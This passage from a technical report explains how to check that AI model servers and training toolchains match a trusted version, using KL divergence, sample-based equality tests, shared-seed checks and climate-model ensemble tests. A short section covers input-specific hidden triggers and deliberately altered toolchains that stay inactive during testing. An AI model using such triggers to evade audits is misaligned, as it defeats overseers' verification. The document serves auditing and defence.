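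The compiler fault affected the choice of the next token. Claude picks each token at random according to the probabilities, after the software has excluded the least likely candidates. To exclude them, the software has to find the most probable tokens, whose probabilities are spread over many chips. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token. The compiler had let some operations use 32-bit numbers while others used 16-bit ones, so they could get different results for which token was most probable. For example, one operation might calculate the highest probability as 0.4010, and another might then search for a token with at least that probability. If the second operation uses the 16-bit format, the same token's probability becomes about 0.4004, and the search finds no match.

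The engineers added a workaround, which they removed in August 2025 when they corrected the mismatch. The workaround had been hiding a second fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones, but on the TPUs it sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most probable token. The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were on, so a prompt could work once and fail the next time. The same code gave correct results on a CPU. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method.

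None of the three faults changed the weights, so a hash of the weights would have matched throughout. Anthropic's benchmarks didn't detect the faults either, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A fault is also harder to detect when it affects few requests. If it lowers accuracy by 10 points on the requests it affects, the overall score falls by 0.08 points when it affects 0.8 percent of requests and by 1.6 points when it affects 16 percent. Either drop could be too small to distinguish from a benchmark's ordinary noise.

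Users complained, but each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It has developed tests that better distinguish working from broken software and plans to run quality tests continuously on the servers customers use.

### Why sound servers give different answers

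A more sensitive test also picks up more harmless differences. At temperature 0, a setting that makes the software always choose the most probable token, a model should in theory repeat its answer exactly. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when prompted 1,000 times at this setting with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

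The main cause of this variation is the batch size. A kernel may split a sum differently when it processes 5 requests together than when it processes 50, and the number depends on how many other people are using the server. The server as a whole is deterministic, because the same set of requests always gives the same results, but the answers vary for a single user, who can't see or control the other requests. People often blame the variation on threads that finish in a random order, but the kernels that run a language model seldom depend on that order.

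Thinking Machines wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of these kernels took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, while the ordinary kernels took 26 seconds.

The number and type of GPUs also matter. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing them, along with batch size, shifted one reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9 percent and its response length by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps, so a different token early on can change the rest of the response. The paper's suggested remedy, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory but does all the arithmetic in 32 bits. This reduces rounding differences, though the order of addition can still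 vary.

In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) removed the effect of the number of GPUs on a model's output. They ran the same prompts with the same seeds in 12 setups, combining three batch sizes with one, two, four or eight GPUs. On problems from a mathematics competition, the model Qwen3-8B gave 12 different outputs per prompt with ordinary kernels and an average of 7.87 with kernels that only corrected for batch size. They then made every setup add numbers in fixed pairs, as Open-1B's code does across machines, so the order stayed the same however many GPUs shared the work. With this change, all 12 outputs matched, but answers took 22 to 63 percent longer than with ordinary kernels.

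### Predicting a GPU's results on an ordinary processor

An auditor who can predict the rounding doesn't need the operator to use slower kernels. Cankaya's program, presented in June 2026, imitates NVIDIA GPUs entirely on an ordinary CPU. Unlike Hawkeye, it can simulate a complete pass through a model, in this case Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion weights. In a test on one attention layer with 4,000 tokens, all 71 million numbers compared matched the GPU's.

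To achieve this, Cankaya had to reproduce the order of additions in every sum and the shortcuts GPUs use to compute functions such as exponentials. For one of these functions, the program uses a 4-gigabyte table of the chip's output for every possible 32-bit input.

The auditor needs to know the weights, the details of the hardware and software setup, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference in Cankaya's experiments. The method fails with kernels that add numbers in whatever order the threads finish, but Cankaya found such kernels only in some software for compressed models. So far, the program imitates only NVIDIA chips, and only for models without separate expert networks.

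With this information, the auditor can rerun a stored request and compare hashes of an intermediate result near the end of the calculation. The comparison needs no tolerance, so even a slight change to a kernel shows up if it alters the numbers for that request. But matching hashes don't verify the later choice of a token, which is where the Claude compiler fault occurred. To detect a similar fault, the auditor would also have to repeat that choice, preferably without the compiler that the server used.

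### Comparing next-token probabilities

An auditor who can't reproduce the exact bits can still measure how far apart two servers' probabilities are. The usual measure is KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a trusted copy gives a token probability p and the server gives it probability q, then:

KL divergence = the sum, over all tokens, of p × ln(p ÷ q)

The result is zero if all the probabilities match, and it grows as they move apart. Suppose the trusted copy gives "yes" 60 percent and "no" 40 percent, while the server gives them 55 and 45 percent:

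0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.55) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.005

Testers usually average this divergence over many positions in many texts. If the server gives zero probability to a token that the trusted copy might choose, the divergence is infinite. A lost top token would therefore be easy to detect, but only if the tester compares the probabilities that the software used for its final choice, because those from one step earlier would look normal.

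Even small divergences can matter in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers and learns to make the rewarded ones more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with fast serving software and calculate the weight updates with separate training software. If the two programs give different probabilities for the same token, the training software calculates updates as if a slightly different model had written the answers.

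In an experiment by Thinking Machines, the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing compensated for this mismatch. With a mathematical correction, training went smoothly and the divergence stayed around 0.001. When the two programs agreed bit for bit, the divergence was exactly zero and training went smoothly without the correction.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-weight model on school mathematics problems. It solved 73 percent of them on the first attempt after training with exact agreement, 68 percent with kernels that corrected only for batch size, and 60 percent with ordinary kernels. *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, by the developers of the serving program vLLM and the training program TorchTitan, similarly reports that exact agreement led to a higher reward in fewer steps, although the run took 2.4 times as long.

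Both comparisons used small models and appear to rest on single runs, so ordinary variation between runs could explain part of the improvement. They still give a practical reason to care about differences that barely affect benchmark scores. If a team accepts new serving software because its test scores match, the next round of training could go worse.

### Comparing samples from two servers

Many services return only text, so outsiders can't calculate the KL divergence directly. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how to compare the answers instead:

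1. Choose a set of prompts, such as the openings of 25 Wikipedia articles.
2. Collect about 10 answers per prompt from a trusted copy and 10 from the server, letting both choose tokens at random as usual.
3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Average these counts for pairs within each source and for pairs across the two sources.
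5. Calculate the test statistic and check how often chance alone would produce one as large.

The statistic is a version of a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

statistic = average match within the trusted answers + average match within the server's answers − 2 × average match across the two

If two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, for each source, and two answers from different sources match at 9, the statistic is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To see whether 6 is unusual, the tester can repeatedly compare two new sets of answers from the trusted copy, or shuffle the original answers between the two sources and recalculate.

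With 50-token answers and a 5 percent false alarm rate, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4 percent. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written.) The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged a service only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights, and 11 of the 31 failed. One service's answers differed from those of Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3 about as much as the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A failure shows that the answers have a different distribution, but not whether the provider compressed the model, changed a setting or made a mistake.

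Passing the test doesn't prove that the distributions are equal, because the statistic depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one server answers "good good" or "bad bad" with equal probability, and another answers "good bad" or "bad good" with equal probability, so the two never give the same answer. Two answers match at one position on average, whether they come from the same server or different ones, so the statistic is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

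Anthropic's routing error would also have been hard to detect with this test in its first weeks. If a fault affects 0.8 percent of requests at random, 250 answers contain two affected ones on average, and there is a 13 percent chance that they contain none. At 16 percent, about 40 would be affected, which would make the fault much easier to detect.

### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which carry more information than the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send only the letter "x" and request one output token, along with the probabilities of the likeliest candidates. They repeat this several times, average each token's log probability, and compare the averages from two dates or two servers. Averaging reduces the harmless fluctuations, and they judge the remaining difference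 by shuffling, as in Model Equality Testing.

Three methods were tested on 290 altered copies of five models, with alterations ranging from a single step of fine-tuning to severe damage. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher score to a comparison with an altered copy than to one between two unaltered copies. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
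|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The log-probability test reliably detected deleted weights even when only one in 1,024 was missing. The algebra questions worked only when about one in 16 was missing, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. However, only 23 percent of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI providers, returned the log-probabilities this test requires.

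Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, test services that return only text by looking for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for most likely first token. They send each of many random prompts three times at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one first token. On these prompts, harmless rounding differences determine which token the model outputs, but a slight change to the model breaks the tie, and the same token then appears every time. The researchers found such prompts for most of the services they tested. Their method was as accurate as tests that use probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

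Both methods are good alarms and poor diagnostic tools, because a new GPU or library can also shift the probabilities or break a tie.

### DiFR: checking each token with a shared seed

The random choice of tokens causes most of the variation between answers, and a tester can remove it by using the same random numbers as the server. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, apply this to a common way of choosing tokens, in which the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. In this invented example, the trusted copy computes the following numbers:

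| Token | Model's score | Shared random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queens | 5.20 | 0.10 | 5.30 |
| Brooklyn | 4.90 | 0.45 | 5.35 |
| Boston | 2.00 | 0.15 | 2.15 |

The trusted copy would pick "Brooklyn". If the server picked it too, the difference is zero. If the server picked "Queens", the difference is 5.35 − 5.30 = 0.05, which rounding could explain. For "Boston" it would be 3.20, which rounding could hardly explain. The tester feeds the server's whole answer to the trusted copy at once, so an early disagreement doesn't throw off the rest of the comparison. The tester then caps extreme values and averages the differences over many tokens.

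To set the threshold, Karvonen and colleagues measured the same average on sound servers that used different GPUs and divided the work differently. More than 98 percent of the tokens matched exactly. Compression to 4 bits was almost perfectly detectable from 300 tokens. Storing the model's working memory of the text in 8 bits, a subtler change, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

They also simulated a fault in which 1 percent of the tokens were chosen at random from the few most likely, regardless of their probabilities. DiFR detected it in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. With a larger Qwen model, the basic version missed the mildest form of this fault when the correctly working servers included several GPU types, because the normal differences between those servers were as large as the fault's effect. Using matching hardware solved the problem, as did giving more weight to rare, large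 differences.

A fault like the one in Claude's compiler should be easier to detect. Whenever the server dropped the token that the trusted copy would have picked, it had to pick another, and the difference could be large. The trusted copy would need to pick tokens with different software, or it might drop the same ones.

The shared seed also makes deliberate imitation harder. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a compressed model so that its answers had the expected average probability. A simpler check based on that average then did little better than guessing, but DiFR still detected the compression.

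DiFR requires the weights, the seeds and knowledge of how the server chooses tokens. A company can meet these requirements for its own servers, but outsiders can't check a closed model this way. Someone also has to decide which differences are acceptable. One widely used library differed from the others about as much as the 8-bit working memory did, and the researchers left it out of their main set of sound servers. Including it would have required a higher threshold, which some real faults would have passed.

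### Changes on rare inputs

All these tests work best when an alteration affects many answers, because a random sample of prompts can miss a rare change. If a change is visible on one prompt in 10,000, a test with 10,000 random prompts has a 63 percent chance of including at least one that reveals it. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 30,000 prompts, since the chance of missing the change on all of them is 0.9999^30,000, or about 0.05. If the change is visible on one prompt in a million, the tester needs about three million prompts for a 95 percent chance. The same arithmetic applies to an auditor who recalculates stored requests. Cankaya estimates that if an operator misreports 0.1 percent of them, checking 3,200 gives a 96 percent chance of including at least one.

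Drawing an affected prompt once may not be enough to detect the alteration. An exact recalculation would show the difference immediately, but a tester who only reads the answers might mistake a changed answer for ordinary variation. Statistical tests usually need several affected answers before the averages change noticeably.

Tests may never trigger a change tied to a specific input. Suppose the change requires three particular tokens at the start of the prompt. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are about two quadrillion possible combinations, so random prompts have practically no chance of including the right one. Prompts from real users will also miss it if nobody normally writes those words. Prompts for which the model's top choices of next token are nearly tied don't help either, because the model can behave exactly as before on all of them.

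Researchers have shown that compiling a model can introduce such changes, so testing only the uncompiled model is not enough. Tests of the compiled version have the same sampling limit. An auditor who suspects a hidden trigger has to examine the toolchain or recompute the requests that seem suspicious with independent software.

### Two models from separate training runs

Behavioral equivalence is a strict and practical standard for comparing two servers that run the same weights. Legitimate differences between their outputs come only from rounding and random sampling. A tester can measure both effects, or remove them by fixing the order of addition and sharing a random seed. Separately trained models differ far more, even when nothing has gone wrong.

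Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between Pythia models that differed only in seed. Before training, the models were fairly similar because they all gave nearly equal probability to every token. They became more alike until about step 256, as they learned how common each word is. They then moved apart until about step 2,000 as they began to use context, although every model's predictions were improving. After that, larger models slowly grew more alike again. The smallest models ended up about as far apart as they had been before training.

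The models differed most on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and agreed most on frequent words and function words such as "the". An alteration that affects how a model uses a rare name would be hard to detect because honest rebuilds vary most on such words.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, provide figures for judging the size of a divergence. They estimated it from the probabilities that models gave to 10,000 texts, and expressed it in bits (using logarithms to base 2) per byte of text:

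| What differed | Typical KL divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| 1,000 training steps, late in the same run | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| The seed, for a model with 410 million weights | about 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Compression to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Compression to 4 bits | 0.49 |
| Two models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two models of any type | 2.2 |

The seed figure comes from one small model, after the researchers excluded two runs with jumps in the loss, while the compression figures are medians for 50 popular models. They therefore don't show that a retrained model is usually closer to the original than a compressed copy. The gap between seeds is also large compared with ordinary serving noise. If a token averages four bytes, 0.1 bits per byte is about 0.4 bits per token, a few hundred times the 0.001 that Thinking Machines measured between its training and serving software, although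 the models, texts and methods differed.

Behavior is still a steadier basis for comparing trained models than weights are. Kishino and colleagues found that, late in a single training run, the squared weight distance from a given checkpoint grew roughly in proportion to the number of further steps, while the KL divergence grew much more slowly. At the typical rate they report, doubling the number of steps raises the divergence by only about 15 percent.

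To test a rebuild by its behavior, an auditor would first have to measure how much behavior varies between honest training runs. All the models should run on the same serving software, so that serving faults don't add to the differences. A threshold from DiFR or a nearly tied prompt would be useless here, because it would flag every honest rebuild. KL divergence could reveal an alteration that moves a model well outside that range, but the variation between seeds would hide an effect as small as the ones these tests detect between servers.

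## Climate models: statistical acceptance when bits no longer match

Climate modelers, like auditors of a rebuilt AI model, need to know how much valid runs differ before they can judge a new one. They run an accepted version of their software many times, measure the spread of the results, and reject a new compiler or computer if its results fall too far outside that spread. This method, called ensemble consistency testing, has found software faults, with a false-alarm rate of about one in 200. However, passing the test doesn't show that two versions produce the same climate.

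The method comes from the Community Earth System Model, a simulation of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice with well over a million lines of code. Repeated runs on the same machine with the same number of processors produce bit-for-bit identical results. A new compiler or computer changes the rounding, and the simulated weather soon diverges, much as training runs do when they start one bit apart, but the climate, meaning the long-term statistics of the weather, should stay the same.

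Developers used to check a new computer by simulating about 400 years of climate on it and asking a senior climate scientist to compare the results with those from a trusted machine. *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (Baker, Hammerling and colleagues, 2015) replaced this slow, subjective procedure with a statistical test. An older quick test had limited how fast a tiny disturbance could grow. It stopped working when disturbances in a new version of the atmosphere model exceeded that limit within a few time steps, even though nothing was wrong.

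### From 151 runs to a pass or a fail

The test works as follows:

1. On a trusted machine, developers simulate the same year 151 times. The runs differ only in random changes of about 10⁻¹⁴ degrees to the starting temperatures.
2. For each run, they average 120 output variables, such as cloud cover, over the year and the whole globe.
3. They put the variables on a common scale by subtracting each one's average across the 151 runs and dividing by its standard deviation.
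4. They convert the variables into principal components, which are weighted sums of the variables that don't correlate with one another, and keep the 50 that account for the most variation.
5. For each component, they set limits two standard deviations either side of the average.
6. They run the new version three times and calculate the same components.
7. The new version fails if at least three components each fall outside their limits in at least two of the three runs.

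Components are useful because many of the variables move together, so checking them one by one would count the same deviation several times. They also reveal unusual combinations, such as heavy rain without clouds, an example from Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*. Suppose rain and cloud cover have a correlation of 0.9, and a new run has rain 1.5 standard deviations above average and clouds 1.5 below. Each value is within its limits. The components are:

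(rain + cloud) ÷ √2, with a standard deviation of √1.9 ≈ 1.38

(rain − cloud) ÷ √2, with a standard deviation of √0.1 ≈ 0.32

The second component is 3 ÷ √2 ≈ 2.12, which is 6.7 standard deviations from its average.

Price-Broncucia and colleagues also show how to calculate the false-alarm rate. If a component follows a bell curve, a harmless run falls outside its limits with probability r = 0.0455. The chance that this happens in at least two of three runs is:

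p = 3r²(1 − r) + r³ ≈ 0.006

With 50 components, the chance that three or more do this is about 0.35 percent. Baker and colleagues found a rate of 0.5 percent by simulation. In practice, a limited number of runs makes the smallest components look less variable than they are, so their limits are too narrow and harmless runs fail more often.

### What the year-long test caught and missed

Baker and colleagues first made five changes that shouldn't affect the climate, such as using another compiler or turning off optimization, and all five passed. They then changed 11 physical settings that climate scientists expected to matter. Ten of these versions failed, with between 9 and 45 components outside their limits. The one that passed had a different setting for horizontal smoothing, which mainly affects small-scale events and extremes such as heavy rain. Such events hardly change a yearly global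 average.

The method also exposed faults that no one had planted. An early version of the test failed only on the supercomputer Mira. Developers found a bug in the cloud code that appeared only on machines that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order. Later, a new sea-ice program that was supposed to leave the climate unchanged failed on every machine, and the developers found several errors that their separate tests of the ice program had missed. A new version of Intel's compiler, set to optimize aggressively, put 38 components outside their limits. The team stopped using it rather than search for the cause.

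Three of eight other supported computers failed narrowly, with four or five components outside their limits. When the researchers repeated the test on two of the three, Mira and Blue Waters, some repetitions passed and others failed. A later study traced Mira's failures to fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes a × b + c with a single rounding, and found that Mira passed with the instruction turned off.

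### Nine time steps instead of a year

In *Nine time steps* (2018), Milroy, Baker and colleagues shortened each simulation from a year to about five hours of simulated time, which cut the computation by a factor of about 70. They still averaged each variable over the globe, but used its value at the ninth time step instead of a yearly average. They also enlarged the accepted ensemble to 350 runs.

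To measure how reliably the test detects a change, the researchers ran each altered version 30 times and tested all 4,060 possible sets of three runs. The ten settings that had failed the year-long test failed in every set, while compiler changes failed in at most 0.1 percent. Turning on fused multiply-add raised the failure rate from 2.1 to 92.2 percent on one newer computer and from 0 to 77.2 percent on another.

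The two tests disagreed about some changes:

| Change | Failure rate, one year | Failure rate, nine steps |
|---|---|---|
| Another random number generator for sunlight and clouds | 4.7% | 99.4% |
| Another time-stepping method | 2.5% | 100% |
| Horizontal smoothing, which passed in 2015 | 33.0% | 100% |
| Bare glacier ice that reflects no sunlight | 12.8% | 96.3% |
| Surfaces north of 57° N that reflect no sunlight | 41.6% | 0.1% |
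| Much faster drainage from deep soil | 30.7% | 0.1% |

The short test detected the glacier change, which affected only 0.36 percent of the grid cells. It also flagged a new random number generator, which shouldn't affect the long-term climate. Milroy and colleagues therefore recommend running the year-long test when the short one fails.

The short test did not detect the missing reflection in the far north because every simulation began on January 1, when almost no sunlight reaches the region, so the faulty code had little effect until spring. Milroy and colleagues designed this change and the soil change to escape the short test. None of the ordinary changes that scientists and engineers suggested passed the short test and failed the long one. That is reassuring about accidental changes, but someone deliberately altering a toolchain could also choose a change that stays inactive during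 the test.

### A bug that a tolerance would miss

Price-Broncucia and colleagues adapted the short test to MPAS-A, another atmosphere model, using 200 accepted runs of 12 steps each. They then tried a common programming mistake in the code that sets minimum values for the air's viscosity in the top three layers. The correct values are one third, two thirds and all of a constant. They wrote a correct general version of this code and a version that miscounted the layers by one, which gave zero, one third and two thirds.

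After 30 time steps, horizontal wind typically differed from the original program's by 0.12430 in the correct version and 0.12436 in the faulty one, so a tolerance on the size of the difference could hardly have separated them. Chaos had made both differences large, but only the mistake had changed the distribution of results, which the ensemble test checks. The correct version failed that test in 0.22 percent of the sets, and the faulty one failed it in all of them.

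The researchers also varied four physical settings. A 10 percent change always failed, and the smallest detectable change ranged from about 0.1 percent to several percent, depending on the setting. Fused multiply-add again caused failures, in 88 percent of the sets, although rounding once should make the arithmetic slightly more accurate. A failure therefore shows that two versions differ, but not which is better. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025), an overview of ways to check such software, similarly describes the aim as finding statistically distinguishable results, not establishing correctness.

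The developers of E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate model, compare an ensemble of simulations from the accepted version with an equally large one from the new version. *Improvements in Reproducibility Testing Through False Discovery Rate Correction* (Kelleher and Mahajan, 2023) describes using 30 simulations from each version, each 14 months long. When a test compares many variables, some will differ by chance. *Enhanced climate reproducibility testing with false discovery rate correction* (Kelleher and Mahajan, 2026) addresses this by limiting the expected share of false alarms among the differences the test flags.

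### Why a pass does not show equivalence

The statistical tests start from the assumption that the two versions of a model are the same and look for evidence against it, so a pass may mean that there is no difference or that the test had too few runs to detect one. The horizontal-smoothing change altered the simulation, yet it passed the year-long test in two thirds of the sets. E3SM's *Climate reproducibility (non-bit-for-bit) testing* therefore goes too far in stating that a pass can mean that a change produces a "statistically identical climate".

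*HECT* (2020), which proposes an alternative test, also criticizes the use of principal components. Reducing the data to a few averages and components can hide real changes, and the method has no theoretical guarantee on how often it misses them.

To show equivalence, a tester needs to choose a margin, m, in advance, as in Singh's comparisons of compressed models. The standard method is the two one-sided tests procedure, which researchers also use to compare generic drugs with the originals. The tester first assumes that the versions differ by at least m, then uses one test to try to rule out a true difference of −m or lower and another to try to rule out one of m or higher. If both succeed, the tester concludes that the difference is smaller than the margin.

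Suppose a team decides in advance that a difference of 0.010 in held-out loss would matter. It trains ten models with each of two toolchains and gets average losses of 2.600 and 2.603, with a standard deviation of 0.006 between runs in both groups. The standard error of the difference is:

0.006 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.0027

The two test results are:

(0.003 + 0.010) ÷ 0.0027 ≈ 4.8

(0.010 − 0.003) ÷ 0.0027 ≈ 2.6

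With 20 runs in total, both must exceed 1.73 for a 5 percent error rate. They do, so the toolchains are equivalent within the margin. The team would reach the same conclusion by checking that the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.010 and 0.010.

The number of runs affects the two kinds of test in opposite ways. With the same averages and standard deviation, the results would be:

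| Runs per toolchain | 90% interval for the difference | Ordinary test finds a difference | Equivalent within 0.010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.007 to 0.013 | No | No |
| 10 | −0.002 to 0.008 | No | Yes |
| 40 | 0.001 to 0.005 | Yes | Yes |

With three runs, the team could truthfully report "no significant difference" even though the new toolchain might be worse by more than the margin. With 40, it would find a real difference that is too small to matter. An ordinary test is therefore easier to pass with fewer runs, while an equivalence test is easier to pass with more, provided the true difference is within the margin. The team has to set the margin before it sees the results, because afterward it could always pick one wide enough to pass.

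The three new runs in the climate test are too few for a strict equivalence test. Even if developers knew the accepted average and spread exactly, three runs would locate a component's new average only to within about 0.95 standard deviations either way, so they couldn't show equivalence within a smaller margin.

### Using an ensemble to check a training toolchain

For model training, an ensemble would provide the run-to-run spread that Tran and Dang's comparison of PyTorch and numbat lacked. A team could start several hundred runs from the same checkpoint, change one bit of one weight in each, and train them all on the same batches with an accepted toolchain. Each new toolchain would then need only three test runs. Varying the seed as well would widen the acceptance limits and hide smaller faults.

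The computing time depends mainly on the length of the runs. Open-1B's ordinary PyTorch version would need about four days for a full run, so 151 full runs would occupy the same 48 GPUs for about 20 months. That many full runs would be infeasible for a model many times larger. But 350 runs of Open-1B for 100 steps each would take about 40 hours, not counting startup time.

The short runs must last long enough for the one-bit change to spread, or even harmless rounding differences will look suspicious. If they last too long, chaotic variation can hide a fault. Price-Broncucia and colleagues count the variables that don't follow a bell curve across the ensemble and choose the run length at which that count levels off. A training team might need to repeat this at several checkpoints, since Liu and colleagues found that some stages of training are much more sensitive than others.

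A short run can also miss a fault that hasn't yet had any effect, as with the dark Arctic. The embedding fault at ByteDance appeared only after more than 3,000 steps, so a 100-step test would probably have passed the faulty kernel.

Moving to another vendor's chips might make a rebuilt model fail the acceptance test even when nothing is wrong, as fused multiply-add did in the climate models. Climate developers partly addressed such problems by combining accepted runs from three compilers. A training team could likewise include runs from several trusted toolchains, though this would widen the acceptance limits.

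Choosing variables is harder for training than for climate models. A climate model already reports more than a hundred physical quantities, while a training program may report little besides the loss and the gradient norm. Price-Broncucia and colleagues stress that the variables must cover the whole model, because the test can't detect a fault that affects none of them. For a language model, the variables could include each layer's gradient size and the held-out loss on different kinds of text. A separate loss for the token that ends a reply might have revealed the fault Amazon found in GLM-5.3-Flash.

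Adding variables also requires a larger ensemble, because the method needs more runs than variables. Testing more components raises the chance of a false alarm. As the Community Earth System Model's atmosphere grew from 108 usable variables to 275, Price-Broncucia and colleagues raised the number of components to 130. With the old limits, the false-alarm rate would have been over 4 percent, so they widened the limits to 2.24 standard deviations and recommended 1,800 accepted runs.

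Running the accepted toolchain more times cannot correct a fault in it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that they can never be sure their accepted ensemble is right. If a team had built its ensemble with the faulty attention kernel from Open-1B's earlier run, the query gradients would have been zero in every run. The method discards variables that never change, so it would have dropped these gradients from the test, and another toolchain with the same fault would have passed.
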